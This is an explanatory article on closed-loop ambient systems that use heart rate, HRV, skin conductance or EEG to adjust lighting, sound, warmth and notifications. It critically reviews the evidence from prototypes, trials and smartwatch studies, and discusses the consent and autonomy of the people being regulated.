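# Ambient systems that optimize people's physiological states, and the problem of consent

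## What are these systems, and how do they turn a body signal into a change in the room?

A closed-loop system measures a state, acts to change it, and measures again to choose its next action, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The closed-loop systems described here read a person's body signals, such as heartbeat, breathing, sweat or brain activity, and use them to estimate how stressed or focused the person is. They then adjust light, sound, warmth or the timing of notifications to shift that estimate. An intervention is ambient if the change in the surroundings is meant to work without the person's attention.

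Suppose an office worker puts on headphones with an optical pulse sensor in the earpiece, linked through her phone to her desk lamp. Her resting pulse is 68 beats per minute. Halfway through a difficult email it climbs to 79 and stays there. Over the next half minute the lamp dims a little and shifts from bluish white to amber, and a slow piano track fades in. Ten minutes later her pulse is back at 68, the lamp returns to white and the music stops. She will have noticed the piano, but she may not have noticed the light changing if it changed slowly enough.

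Two prototypes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology come close to this scene. *EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes earphones that read the wearer's pulse and start a spoken meditation when the readings suggest stress. *Calmables* (Zitz, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a pulse-reading ring to switch on gentle infrared warmth at the ear. Both are demonstrations, but their published control rules are detailed enough to follow from sensor to action.

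### What the sensors measure

Heart rate is the number of heartbeats per minute, and heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive beats. Earphones, rings and watches measure both by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which changes as each beat pushes blood through the vessels. Software finds the peaks in the recorded signal and times the gaps between them.

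If four successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds, they average 810 ms, which makes a heart rate of 74 beats per minute. A common measure of heart rate variability (HRV), the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), uses the changes from each gap to the next, here +20, −30 and +40 ms. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) describes the calculation, which squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the square root of that average.

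RMSSD = √[(20² + 30² + 40²) / 3] = √(2,900 / 3) ≈ 31 ms

Four even gaps of 810 ms would give the same heart rate but an RMSSD of zero. In practice the calculation uses many more beats. The conventional minimum recording is five minutes, though researchers have proposed windows as short as ten seconds.

RMSSD is linked to calm through the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart without conscious effort. The parasympathetic branch, dominant at rest, can alter the heartbeat in under a second, while the sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for exertion, takes more than five seconds. Rapid beat-to-beat changes therefore mostly reflect parasympathetic activity, so designers read a high RMSSD as a sign of relaxation. They use it as a proxy because nobody can measure relaxation directly, and its accuracy needs separate discussion.

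Breathing moves the chest or abdomen, which a stretch belt can record. It also shows in the pulse, because the heart speeds up on the in-breath and slows on the out-breath.

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. As *Biosensing and Actuation* explains, a sensor passes a weak current between two electrodes on the skin, and sweat alters the reading. The signal combines a slowly drifting level with quicker responses. Most sweat glands cool the body, but those on the palms react more to psychological stimuli than to heat, according to *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*, which is why the signal is treated as a measure of arousal. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, a review of wearables for controlling room climate, notes that sweating often begins before a person feels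 too warm, so a controller could act on discomfort the wearer has not yet noticed.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands, including theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). Laboratory equipment costs tens of thousands of dollars. *Remote collection of electrophysiological data with brain wearables* reports that consumer headsets and headphones cost a tenth of that or less.

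### From pulse to lamp

*Physiological Computing* (Jacucci, Fairclough and Solovey, 2015) divides the process into collecting data, analysing it and translating the result into a command. Most of the engineering goes into the analysis, which begins with cleaning the data, because a turn of the head can disturb an optical pulse reading more than a heartbeat does.

If the sensor misses the beat between the first two of the four gaps above, they merge into a single gap of 1,620 ms, and RMSSD jumps from 31 to 588 ms. A program without error checks would classify this as deep relaxation. EarStreAM uses a motion sensor to subtract the effects of movement, filters out frequencies outside the range of a heartbeat, and discards gaps shorter than 250 ms or longer than 2,000 ms. The false gap would pass that last test, so EarStreAM also removes values far from the median. When contact with the ear is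 poor, the software reports no readings.

The software next estimates the person's state, which requires knowing what is normal for her. EarStreAM calculates a baseline that gives 30% weight to typical values for the wearer's age, gender and fitness, and 70% to five minutes of her own measurements. By default, it registers stress when heart rate is more than 10% above baseline and HRV is more than 10% below. For a wearer with a baseline pulse of 68 beats per minute and an RMSSD (a measure of HRV) of 40 ms, that means a pulse above about 75 and an RMSSD below 36 ms. The software repeats the comparison every three seconds and acts only if the stress reading persists. Because climbing stairs also raises the pulse, the software doesn't start the meditation if it has detected sustained movement in the previous five minutes.

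Calmables turns warmth on and off using only heart rate. The wearer first sits still for 30 seconds while the phone computes the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of her pulse. Warming starts once the pulse exceeds θ = μ + 3σ for three consecutive readings, and ends once it stays below μ + 0.2(θ − μ) for three. With a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the warmth comes on above 76 and goes off below 71.2. The gap between the thresholds keeps the device from switching on and off repeatedly when the pulse hovers around one value. Zitz and colleagues call heart rate an inspectable control signal, not a reliable stress classifier. The more ambitious *MindMelody* (2026) decodes EEG into estimates of how pleasant and how intense the listener's emotion is, and feeds those to a music generator.

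The action can be simple or elaborate. In EarStreAM, a large language model writes the meditation in segments of about 280 words, and a speech program reads them aloud. After each segment, the software checks only heart rate, because HRV recovers more slowly, and it stops when heart rate is back at baseline.

This repeated check closes the loop. *Coupling the Heart to Musical Machines* (2025) describes such a loop in music, where sound changes the heart rate, which changes the sensor reading, which changes the sound. Many products that use body signals lack this repeated check. The music selector in *Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) averages a listener's heart rate over a whole recording session and, for relaxation, picks a track whose tempo matches the resting pulse or falls slightly below it. The selector responds to the body but doesn't test within the session whether the track helped.

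### Fixed rules and learned policies

Both Karlsruhe prototypes run on fixed rules, so anyone who reads the thresholds can predict what will set each device off. *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, uses the term "hard-coded" for designs in which a signal triggers a predetermined response whatever else is going on.

The alternative is to let the person's own reactions shape the rule. Fairclough, in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, sketches how. The system starts with a repertoire of possible responses, tries one, checks whether the person's state moved the right way, and tags the response with a value that makes it more or less likely next time. In the simplest version the update is

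new value = old value + α × (observed effect − old value)

where α sets how fast old experience gives way to new. If amber light has so far lowered a worker's pulse by 2 beats on average, and today it falls by 6, then with α = 0.1 the value rises to 2.4. After some weeks the software holds a ranking of what works on her in particular. Early on, Fairclough expects such a system to seem erratic, because it has to try things in order to learn.

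Reinforcement learning generalises this idea. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule linking situations to actions) to increase that reward. *Perception-Guided EEG Analysis* (2025) applies it to music. A chip uses the listener's EEG to score attention and relaxation from 0 to 100. The program receives these scores and can change the tempo in steps of 5 beats per minute or switch the style to lead the listener towards a target state.

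Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, did the same for warmth. Their earlier controller had used predefined logic to find a consensus temperature for shared rooms. This time they trained a separate model for each participant, which uses heart rate, skin temperature and weather data to estimate the probability that the person wants the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. Three learning algorithms then chose temperature changes, with a reward for predicted comfort and a penalty for needless or unstable changes. A contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate reward of each choice, achieved the highest predicted comfort. All of this ran on recorded data, so no real room changed temperature and the comfort results were only predictions.

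### Where the idea came from

The closed loop through the body goes back to aviation research. Automation had left pilots with little to do for long stretches, and NASA engineers wanted to know how much automation a person could work with and still stay engaged. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes an experiment in which volunteers' EEG switched a task between manual and automated modes. The experiment also tested how well different EEG indices tracked engagement. If an index tracks engagement, a loop that counteracts each change in the index should stabilize, and a loop that amplifies each change should become unstable. Of the candidate indices, beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power showed this pattern best.

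Two other lines of work joined this one. In *Affective Computing* (1997), the MIT researcher Rosalind Picard argued that computers need affective abilities "to function with intelligence and sensitivity toward humans" (quoted in Salah and El Ali, *Affective User Interfaces*). Her argument gave computer scientists a reason to treat emotion as an input. Around the same time, Philips, and later the European Commission's advisers, began to promote ambient intelligence, a vision of rooms full of small, unobtrusive computers that sense who is present and adapt. These systems would adjust the walls and lamps around a person, rather than a task the person was attending to, as NASA's loop did with pilots.

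### Three ways to use the same lamp

In biofeedback, people see or hear their own body signals so that they can learn to change them deliberately. A lamp can serve as the display. In February 2025 the magazine Tech Briefs described a system that NASA was offering for licence, in which a worn sensor transmits to receivers around a home, car or cockpit. Software compares the wearer's signals with stored patterns of desirable and undesirable states, and changes the lighting or sound as a reward when she gets closer to a desirable one. She uses this feedback as she tries to change her own pulse.

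A system that makes suggestions might tell a user that her pulse has been high for ten minutes and offer to dim the lamp, which she can decline. An ambient intervention dims the lamp without notice. The same sensor can support either design. Fairclough describes a computer that detects frustration and could offer help, propose a break or switch the current music to a calming playlist. In *Smart office uses biosensors and machine learning to optimize individual work environments* (2018), MIT Media Lab likewise imagines a workspace that can "recommend or automate". Salah and El Ali report that researchers have tried calming music and soft ambient light for angry drivers, but caution that such measures can themselves be distracting or patronising.

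EarStreAM fits none of the three neatly. It starts without the user's permission at that moment, but nobody could miss a voice in the ear giving instructions to relax. Acting without permission in the moment is therefore different from acting unnoticed, though a lamp that changes slowly can do both.

### Who sets the goal

Somebody has to choose the target for every closed loop. The occupant is the person whose state the system measures and tries to change. The operator is whoever sets the target, who may be an employer, a maker, a carer, or the occupant herself. (Aviation papers use "operator" for the pilot, who is the occupant in these terms.) The operator's role can also be split. An EarStreAM wearer picks the voice and the style of meditation and can adjust the threshold, but the designers decided that a pulse above baseline calls for a remedy.

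Fairclough calls such a system a "machine with an agenda" and says that line managers, colleagues, family, the designer and the company that supplied the technology may have a stake in that agenda, as well as the user. He writes that a loop that raises productivity could "enfranchise the board of directors whilst enslaving their employees". The same sensor, lamp and learning rule will calm a worker or keep her at her desk for longer, depending on the one line of code that defines the reward.

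This bears on her autonomy, which means governing one's own life by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. A lamp serves those reasons if it calms her because she wanted to be calm, but may bypass them if it calms her because her manager wanted fewer complaints. It also bears on consent, which is valid when a capable person gives permission, understands what she is permitting and is free to refuse. By putting on the headphones she agreed to something, but hardly to each change of the light. Fairclough asks designers to let users switch the adaptation off at any time and remove individual responses from the system's repertoire. Switching it off is an override, an occupant's act of reversing or stopping what the system has done, and she can only override a change she knows about. Removing responses in advance works better for changes she would not notice, provided the list is short and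 legible. With a learned policy, she can read the whole list and still not know which responses the software will come to use most often, or when it will use them.

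## Do changes in light, sound and notifications shift stress and focus?

A lamp controlled by a pulse sensor may not help the person sitting under it, or it may help only as much as the same light on a timer or a wall switch, in which case the sensor adds nothing. Researchers have tested the effects of light, sound and notification timing far more often than they have tested whether controlling them with a sensor improves the results.

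### Five scenes in a windowless office

The fullest test of an entire room comes from the MIT Media Lab. *Mediated Atmospheres* (Zhao, Azaria and Paradiso, 2017) describes a 4.2 by 2.8 metre office with twenty controllable ceiling lights, a wide projection screen at the front of the desk and noise-cancelling headphones. Four scenes combined video, sound and light: a forest stream in dim, warm light; a bright university library; kites in a blue sky with the sound of waves; and a walk through crowds in Tokyo's Shibuya district. The fifth scene was the plain office.

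Twenty-nine students and office workers spent about an hour there and went through all five scenes in random order. In each scene they did a reading exercise from a graduate entrance test, took a break, and then rated how well the scene would suit concentrated work and recovery from mental effort. A chest strap recorded their heartbeats. The scenes changed on a schedule, not in response to the sensors, so this was not yet a closed loop.

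People rated how well they thought each of the room's scenes could support recovery and focus, on a scale from −2 to 2. For recovery, the forest averaged 1.21 and the plain office −0.44. The kites and the Tokyo street also scored higher than the office. For focus, no scene scored significantly higher than the plain office, which averaged 0.64, and the Tokyo street scored much lower, at −1.00.

The team measured HRV as the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats over one-minute windows (SDNN). They then converted each reading to a z-score, its distance from that person's own average in standard deviations. HRV averaged 0.08 in the scenes a person had rated restorative and −0.14 in the rest. If ratings and HRV were unrelated, a gap this large would occur about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The averages for focus and non-focus scenes were 0.03 and −0.07, a gap that chance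 could easily produce (p = 0.17).

Zhao and colleagues also describe HRV in restorative scenes as "1.5 times higher", but that figure means little. It comes from dividing the gap between the average z-scores, 0.22, by the size of the lower one, 0.14. A z-score of zero is the person's own average, not an absence of HRV, so the ratio becomes very large whenever the lower average happens to be near zero. The same formula gives a 141% difference between focus and non-focus scenes, where there was no statistically reliable difference, and a difference of −1,504% for the angle of the head. For someone whose HRV averages 50 ms with a standard deviation of 15 ms, the 0.22 gap is about 3 ms.

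A more serious weakness is how the team sorted the scenes. A scene counted as restorative for anyone who rated it above average, and people gave their ratings after the break, at the end of each session. Someone who relaxed in the library for an unrelated reason may therefore have rated the library as restorative. The restoration score also included a question about how much the person liked the scene. The order of the scenes was random, but their labels depended on these ratings, and the paper doesn't compare HRV between specific scenes, such as the forest and the plain office. The result therefore links HRV to how people rated a scene, but leaves open whether the scene changed their HRV. The team had also picked HRV as one of the three most promising signals in a preliminary analysis, which makes a chance finding more likely than the p-value suggests.

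The evidence on focus is thin. In scenes they rated good for concentration, people held their heads lower, towards the laptop, and face-tracking software detected a neutral expression slightly more often. The team dropped a quarter of the recordings because the software lost track of too many faces. The team also tested attention directly with the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations; people in good control of their attention can hold off the flips for longer. Scores did not differ significantly between focus scenes and the others. Participants did better in the library than in the Tokyo street, but doing better than in a street scene is weak evidence of a benefit in an office. The paper reports no scores for the reading exercise, the task closest to actual work.

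People also disagreed widely about the scenes. Some found the Tokyo street restful, while others found it had the opposite effect. This disagreement is the best argument for a room that adapts to each person, and the team later built one.

### Nine people in a closed loop

*Real-time Work Environment Optimization using Multimodal Media and Body Sensor Network* (Zhao, Seitinger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same kind of office, controlled by signals from the occupant's body. Nine people tried it, including some specialists in the built environment. The system could follow fixed rules (the preset mode) or learn from the person's responses (the learning mode).

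With the learning mode, people spent more time focused when the system optimized for both focus and recovery than when it optimized for focus alone. They also spent twice as long in a state of high recovery when the system targeted recovery instead of focus. The focus result suggests that adding recovery as a second goal would help even an operator who cares only about concentration. An obvious explanation is that people's attention tires, and a system that optimizes only for focus has no recovery goal that would lead it to offer breaks.

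These results come from only nine people, and in a group that small, a simple sign test reaches significance only if at least eight respond in the same direction. Both comparisons tested the same controller with different goals, so neither shows that it works better than an ordinary office or a scene the person picks by hand. The controller relied on a model of the user's physiological state. If the same model also measured the minutes of focus, the study shows that the room can change the model's readings, but not that people concentrated better. Participants still rated the system as easy to use, with scores above 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

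### Lamps that display stress

Yu, Hu and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology used coloured lamps for biofeedback in *DeLight* (2018). In their first experiment, 12 university researchers did timed mental arithmetic for five minutes under each of three conditions. The lamps gave no feedback in one condition. In the other two, the colour shifted as the person's heart rate rose, from yellow to orange in one and from cyan to blue in the other, and deepened as heart rate variability (HRV) fell.

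| Lamps | Heart rate, change from rest | HRV (SDNN), change from rest | Felt stress, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | +9.1% | −9.8% | 4.2 |
| Turning blue | +2.6% | −8.4% | 5.5 |
| Turning orange | +2.6% | +1.8% | 6.3 |

Orange light produced the best physiological results, with little rise in heart rate and steady HRV, but people reported feeling the most stressed under it. A controller targeting HRV would have chosen the orange lamp and recorded the result as a success.

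The instructions explain much of this. Before the feedback rounds, the experimenters told participants that the light might change colour when their stress rose, and that they should try to relax to bring it back. People responded by breathing deeply, which raises HRV within minutes whatever their mood. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat SDNN in this experiment mainly as a sign of how far people regulated their breathing. The experimenters did not give that instruction in the round without feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the light from the effect of being asked to relax. The paper also does not report arithmetic scores, which would show whether attending to the lamp led people to give fewer correct answers.

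In the second experiment, on relaxation, twenty students did a stressful colour-naming test, then spent five minutes breathing slowly with the help of either the lamps or a waveform on a tablet. With the lamps, brightness moved from the room into a small hand-held light as they breathed in, and back out as they breathed out. Breathing slowed from about 16 breaths a minute at rest to 7 with the lamps and 8 with the tablet, and HRV rose by similar amounts with both. But students rated their relaxation higher after using the lamps (7.5) than after using the tablet (5.2) or at rest (6.9), and their skin showed fewer bursts of arousal with the lamps.

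Light seems to be a more pleasant breathing guide than a screen. No group breathed slowly for five minutes with nothing to look at, so we don't know how much either display contributed. These participants were also watching the lamps on purpose. The blue light in the arithmetic experiment comes closer to an ambient intervention, since the designers meant the colour itself to be soothing. It kept heart rate down but not felt stress.

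### Warmth and meditation at the ear

Calmables is the only one of the two Karlsruhe prototypes with reported outcomes. Zitz and colleagues put 18 people through a standard laboratory stress test, then gave them 15 minutes to recover while wearing either the warming earpiece or an identical-looking one that stayed cold. On a scale of 1 to 7, wearers of the warm version rated their relaxation at 5.5 on average, and wearers of the cold version at 2.8. They rated how much the device had supported their recovery at 5.6 and 2.9, respectively.

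Those are big differences, and the study has a placebo, which most of this research lacks. But the groups were tiny (the averages are consistent with groups of eight and ten), and people can feel whether their ears are warm, so anyone who expected warmth and felt none could guess which version they had. The study also compared warmth only with no warmth, so it did not test whether warmth works better when the pulse triggers it than when it stays on. Zitz and colleagues report no heart rate or HRV results from the recovery period, and suggest that later studies measure HRV, breathing and the stress hormone cortisol.

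EarStreAM is only a demonstration, which Hummel and colleagues designed so that conference visitors could trigger a meditation within minutes. The baseline takes 30 seconds, the stress threshold drops from 10% to 3%, and visitors can opt for cold water and mental arithmetic to raise their pulse. At 3%, someone with a resting pulse of 68 passes the heart-rate threshold at just over 70, which ordinary fluctuation could produce. The demonstration shows that the chain from sensor to spoken meditation works. It would take a trial to find out whether the meditation lowers anyone's stress or interrupts them at a bad moment.

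### Notifications on a schedule

Notifications have better evidence, from more people over a longer time, although the best-known trial used no body sensors. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) recruited smartphone owners in India through an online labour market. After a week of normal use, an app randomly assigned each person to one of four notification schedules for the next two weeks: as usual, batched hourly, batched three times a day (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or none. People could still open any app to check for messages.

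People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported less stress, better mood, better attention and more control over their phones than people who received them as usual. Switching notifications off entirely brought few of these benefits and raised anxiety and the fear of missing out.

Random assignment and two weeks of ordinary life make this a stronger test than an hour in a laboratory. But participants knew which schedule they were on, and the benefits are self-reported. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, the researchers' own summary, notes that the study took no objective measures of learning or memory. The analysis covers the 237 people who finished and excludes the 108, nearly a third, who did not. Fitz and colleagues found similar completion rates in the treatment and control groups, which makes serious bias less likely.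 Their sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably but would often have missed small ones.

This result does not show that a closed-loop system would work as well. Fitz and colleagues attribute the harm of notifications partly to their unpredictable timing, and the batches in their study arrived at times people knew in advance. A phone that holds messages until its owner's pulse settles would deliver them at times the owner could not predict. It might reduce interruptions at bad moments but lose whatever part of the benefit came from predictability.

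### Randomizing every prompt

Researchers study prompts that respond to a person's state under the name "just-in-time adaptive interventions". A phone or wearable detects a state such as stress and suggests an exercise at that moment. Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, still described the evidence for these interventions as limited.

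The effects of light, sound and notifications on stress are hard to test because stress usually passes without help. If a system responds when stress peaks, its sensor will nearly always record a decline afterwards. When the office worker's pulse settled after her difficult email, much of the fall would probably have happened whatever the lighting. A learning rule that scores amber light by the change that follows it will attribute this natural recovery to the light, and so will an experimenter who only compares stress before and after.

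A micro-randomized trial separates the effect of a prompt from natural recovery. Whenever a prompt could be sent, the software randomly decides whether to send it, then measures the person's state shortly afterwards. An ordinary trial assigns each person only once, to treatment or control. Thirty people with six possible prompts a day for two weeks produce 2,520 random assignments, and each person supplies both treated and untreated moments. Natural recovery occurs in both, so it cancels out of the comparison.

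Randomizing at calm moments as well as stressed ones also shows what the sensor is worth. Suppose that after moments flagged as stressful, people rate their stress at 3.6 out of 5 without a prompt and 3.2 with one, and that after other moments the ratings are 2.3 and 2.2. Then

effect at flagged moments = 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4

effect at other moments = 2.2 − 2.3 = −0.1

contribution of timing = −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3

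If the last figure were zero, the exercise might still be useful, but a timer could deliver it just as well. The method captures effects only over minutes or hours, and a prompt at noon may still be affecting someone at two o'clock, when the next draw comes. People also know when they have received a prompt. They might not notice a lamp that changes slowly enough, so ambient interventions suit this design unusually well.

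*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) describes two preregistered trials that tested whether the timing of one-minute exercises matters. The software predicts a person's HRV from how much they are moving and detects readings more than half a standard deviation below the prediction. For example, if the predicted HRV is 40 ms and the standard deviation is 12 ms, any reading under 34 ms counts as a drop. The trials compare exercises sent during these drops with the same exercises sent at random times. This is the right comparison for a closed-loop system because only the reason for sending the exercise differs.

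Such a test depends on accurate sensing, which was a problem in one trial with smokers. *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, 2025) reports on 38 people who wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors for two weeks around the day they quit. The software was supposed to detect strong negative feelings from heartbeat and breathing, and smoking from breathing and hand movements, then randomly send or withhold a short mindfulness exercise or motivational message. It failed to detect either as planned, so the analysis had to rely on moments when the sensors indicated that people were feeling fairly calm or not smoking. The trial therefore did not test its main idea, which was to help people at the moment of distress.

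Even at those moments, the prompts had only a small effect. Vinci found less negative feeling after a prompt than without one, but only in the final week. The study tested seven outcomes, including craving and motivation to quit, across three overlapping periods, so one positive result may well be luck. The main analysis also left out people who wore the sensors too little or skipped too many exercises. That is reasonable for a first test of whether the prompts have any effect, but it tends to overstate the benefit of a system that many people might abandon.

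*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, a protocol from January 2025, describes a larger, more conventional trial with 213 people. Everyone receives standard stress-management material, and one group also receives prompts timed to each person's risk of stress. Analysis had not begun as of that date. The trial can show whether adding the timed prompts helps, but not whether the timing matters, because the control group gets no prompts.

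### A product on the market's edge

Closed-loop claims have reached consumer products. *Scientists develop device to reduce stress* (Kim, 2026), a Newsweek article from November, describes SONA, a device that mildly stimulates the ear branch of the vagus, the main nerve of the parasympathetic system. In sessions of 10 to 20 minutes, SONA reads HRV and breathing, stimulates the nerve, reads again and adjusts the dose. It is a closed loop but hardly ambient, since the user puts it on and sits through a session.

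Its founder, Jane Ollis, told Kim that in the company's proof-of-concept studies HRV shifted towards rest in every healthy volunteer. Sham-controlled studies, in which some people wear a device that gives no real stimulation, are still to come. Ollis concedes that earlier research found inconsistent effects of ear stimulation on HRV, and blames this on giving everyone the same dose. In support, Ollis cites a migraine trial in which stimulation at 1 Hz reduced headache days by 7.0 a month and stimulation at 25 Hz by 3.3. That trial is good evidence that the dose matters, but it compared two fixed settings and did not test whether adjusting the dose to each person's HRV improves on the better one.

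Mintimer Missarov, a psychiatrist whom Kim interviewed, knew of no study showing that adaptive stimulation gives better sleep than the same device on a fixed setting. He added that SONA sessions include a guide for slow breathing, which raises HRV on its own, so the breathing may account for most of the effect. The relaxation experiment with DeLight supports this. Breathing at 7 or 8 breaths a minute raised HRV without nerve stimulation, and by about the same amount whether people followed lamps or a tablet.

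### What the sensor adds

The largest effects in this research are in people's own ratings, from studies where they knew or could guess what they were getting. The shifts were small or absent in measurements that expectation influences less, such as HRV and the attention test in the MIT office. It is reasonable to believe that pleasant light, sound or warmth makes people feel calmer for a while, and that predictable batches of notifications make a working day feel less stressful. There is much less evidence for effects on focus.

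We don't know how long these effects last. The MIT participants spent roughly ten minutes in each scene, DeLight's sessions lasted five minutes, and Calmables' recovery period lasted fifteen. Novelty could explain much of such short effects, and after a month people might stop responding to the forest or find it irritating. Only the trials of notifications and prompts followed people through two weeks of daily life, and neither of the two with results managed to test the effect of offering help when stress was detected.

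The most clearly missing comparison is between light and sound that respond to a person's own body and the same light and sound delivered without regard to it. Experimenters could replay to one person the sequence of changes that another person's body had triggered, so that both get the same amount of amber light and music but only one gets it in response to her own pulse. Without this comparison, nobody can say that reading a worker's heartbeat makes her lamp more calming. Experimenters could also give a third group a dial to set the lamp themselves. If workers did as well with the dial, giving them that control could avoid most of the difficulty over consent.

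## How well do body signals show stress, focus or wellbeing?

A worker who sets her lamp with a dial goes by how she feels, but a lamp that follows her pulse has to infer it, and many things besides stress affect the pulse. Exercise raises heart rate and lowers heart rate variability (HRV), and standing up from a chair does the same within seconds. A strong coffee can disturb both measures for hours, and a fever can do so all day.

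Pleasant excitement is also hard to tell apart from dread using body signals. Puri (2026), in *Why Two Emotions Can Produce the Exact Same Biometric Signal*, describes waiting nervously to give a keynote speech while a smart ring showed much the same heart-rate pattern and stress score as in a Pilates class. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed*, the psychologist Eiko Fried says a faster heartbeat could mean fear, excitement, stress or sexual arousal.

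Even if stress always raised the pulse, a raised pulse would be weak evidence of stress because its other causes are so common. A motion sensor like EarStreAM's can help rule out exercise, but not other causes, such as coffee or good news.

### Three months with a smartwatch

The largest test of whether a consumer device tracks what people feel comes from a Dutch project on early warning signs of depression. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students a Garmin watch to wear for 85 days. A phone app prompted them four times a day to rate the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning to report whether they had slept well.

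Every three minutes the watch used heart rate, HRV and activity to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. It also produced a "body battery" score, meant to show how much energy the wearer has left. Garmin has not published either formula in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The researchers averaged the scores over the half hour around each survey and tested whether they correlated with the student's answers. They had enough data from 730 students for stress, 781 for tiredness and 709 for sleep.

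| Student's rating, 1 to 7 | Watch measure | Change in watch measure per extra point | Standardized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed right now | Stress score, 0 to 100 | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Tired right now | Body battery, 0 to 100 | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| Slept well last night | Hours of sleep | +0.33 hours | 0.26 |

The last column puts the three on a common scale. It shows how many standard deviations the watch measure changes when a student's rating rises by one standard deviation. Zero would mean no link, and 1 or −1 would mean a perfect link.

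For stress, the link between the watch's scores and students' own ratings is close to zero. A student who went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would gain about 3 points on the watch's 100-point scale (6 × 0.49). Time of day made far more difference, with scores averaging 19 points higher at midday and 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. Students' own ratings account for less than 0.1% of the variation in a student's watch score over time, calculated by squaring the standardized figure.

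The link also varied from student to student, with a standard deviation of 1.29 around the average of 0.49. If it follows a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, the watch score went down slightly for about 35% of students when they felt more stressed. The average change for stress didn't depend much on how the researchers lined up the two kinds of data. It stayed between 0.17 and 0.67 per point across the 15 combinations of time window and delay they tried.

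The watch gives no stress score while it detects physical activity, so exercise is not the main explanation. Careless answering can't be the whole explanation either, because the same students' sleep ratings did follow the watch's sleep record. Each extra point of sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of sleep. Sleep is easier to measure, though, because it is partly a visible behaviour in which people lie still for hours.

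Siepe and colleagues suggest that excitement produces some of the mismatch, and that the body's stress response and what people call stress may be different things. They cite a vaccination study that used the same model of watch, in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time after the injection, even in people who reported no side effects. The immune reaction did put a kind of strain on the body, but a lamp that responded to those scores would have been responding to that reaction and not to what people call stress.

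Some features of the study may have made the link look weaker than it is. The students were mostly calm, with an average stress rating of 2.4 out of 7, and the project did not enrol people with moderate or severe depression. About 57% of watch scores were at or below 25, the range Garmin labels as rest, and an unusual number were exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the formula may keep scores low so that users are not told too often that they are stressed. A study of people with more severe stress, using a device with a published formula, might find a closer match.

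### The same watch in a laboratory

Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, tested the same Garmin model under controlled conditions. After a pilot with 29 people, they ran a preregistered study in which 60 people wore the watch and a chest strap while alternating between restful and mentally stressful tasks. The watch's stress score differed between the two kinds of task and correlated with the heart rate and HRV that the strap recorded.

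When the researchers tried to predict how stressed people said they felt, however, plain heart rate worked best and Garmin's score added very little. Combining several signals into a score doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of felt stress, which favours Calmables' approach of using heart rate alone.

The two Garmin studies can both be right. In a laboratory, people stay in one place, drink no coffee during the session, and switch between conditions that the experimenters chose to be as different as possible. In daily life, differences in stress are smaller and other causes of a fast pulse are common. A sensor in a room would measure people in daily life, so the student study is the better guide to how it would perform.

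Focus can be hard to tell apart from stress, because researchers often induce stress with demanding mental work, such as the timed arithmetic in the DeLight experiment. A worker absorbed in a hard problem she enjoys may therefore produce the same readings as someone under strain, and a room that tries to calm her would interrupt the state she wanted. Neither Garmin study measured focus. Focus should be easier to check than stress, because experimenters can count errors and time responses, although people can perform well while their minds wander.

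Sensors may detect stress better over longer periods. Sleep Review reported that a University of Vermont study of college students who wore Oura rings found consistent links between perceived stress and both sleep time and HRV. Such data might show that a student is having a bad month, but adjusting a lamp to her stress would require measuring it at a given moment.

### Do emotions have distinct bodily patterns?

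A combination of signals might identify a state even when each signal alone is ambiguous. For example, fear and excitement could both raise the pulse but differ in breathing, sweat and skin temperature. Researchers have long disagreed about whether they do, as part of a dispute about the nature of emotion.

On the classical view, each emotion has its own pattern of autonomic activity, which researchers compare to a fingerprint. Instances of anger vary, but their patterns are similar enough to identify them as anger. On the constructionist view, people apply the label "anger" to very different episodes. Someone may shout, freeze or cry in anger, and the body prepares for the action needed in that situation. If this view is right, the same emotion should come with many patterns, some of them shared with other emotions.

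Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested the two views in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* by pooling 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced an emotion and measured the body's response. Emotions changed the body, with average increases in 59% of the autonomic measures. But the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion varied widely between studies. Differences in method, such as using films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the average changes smaller.

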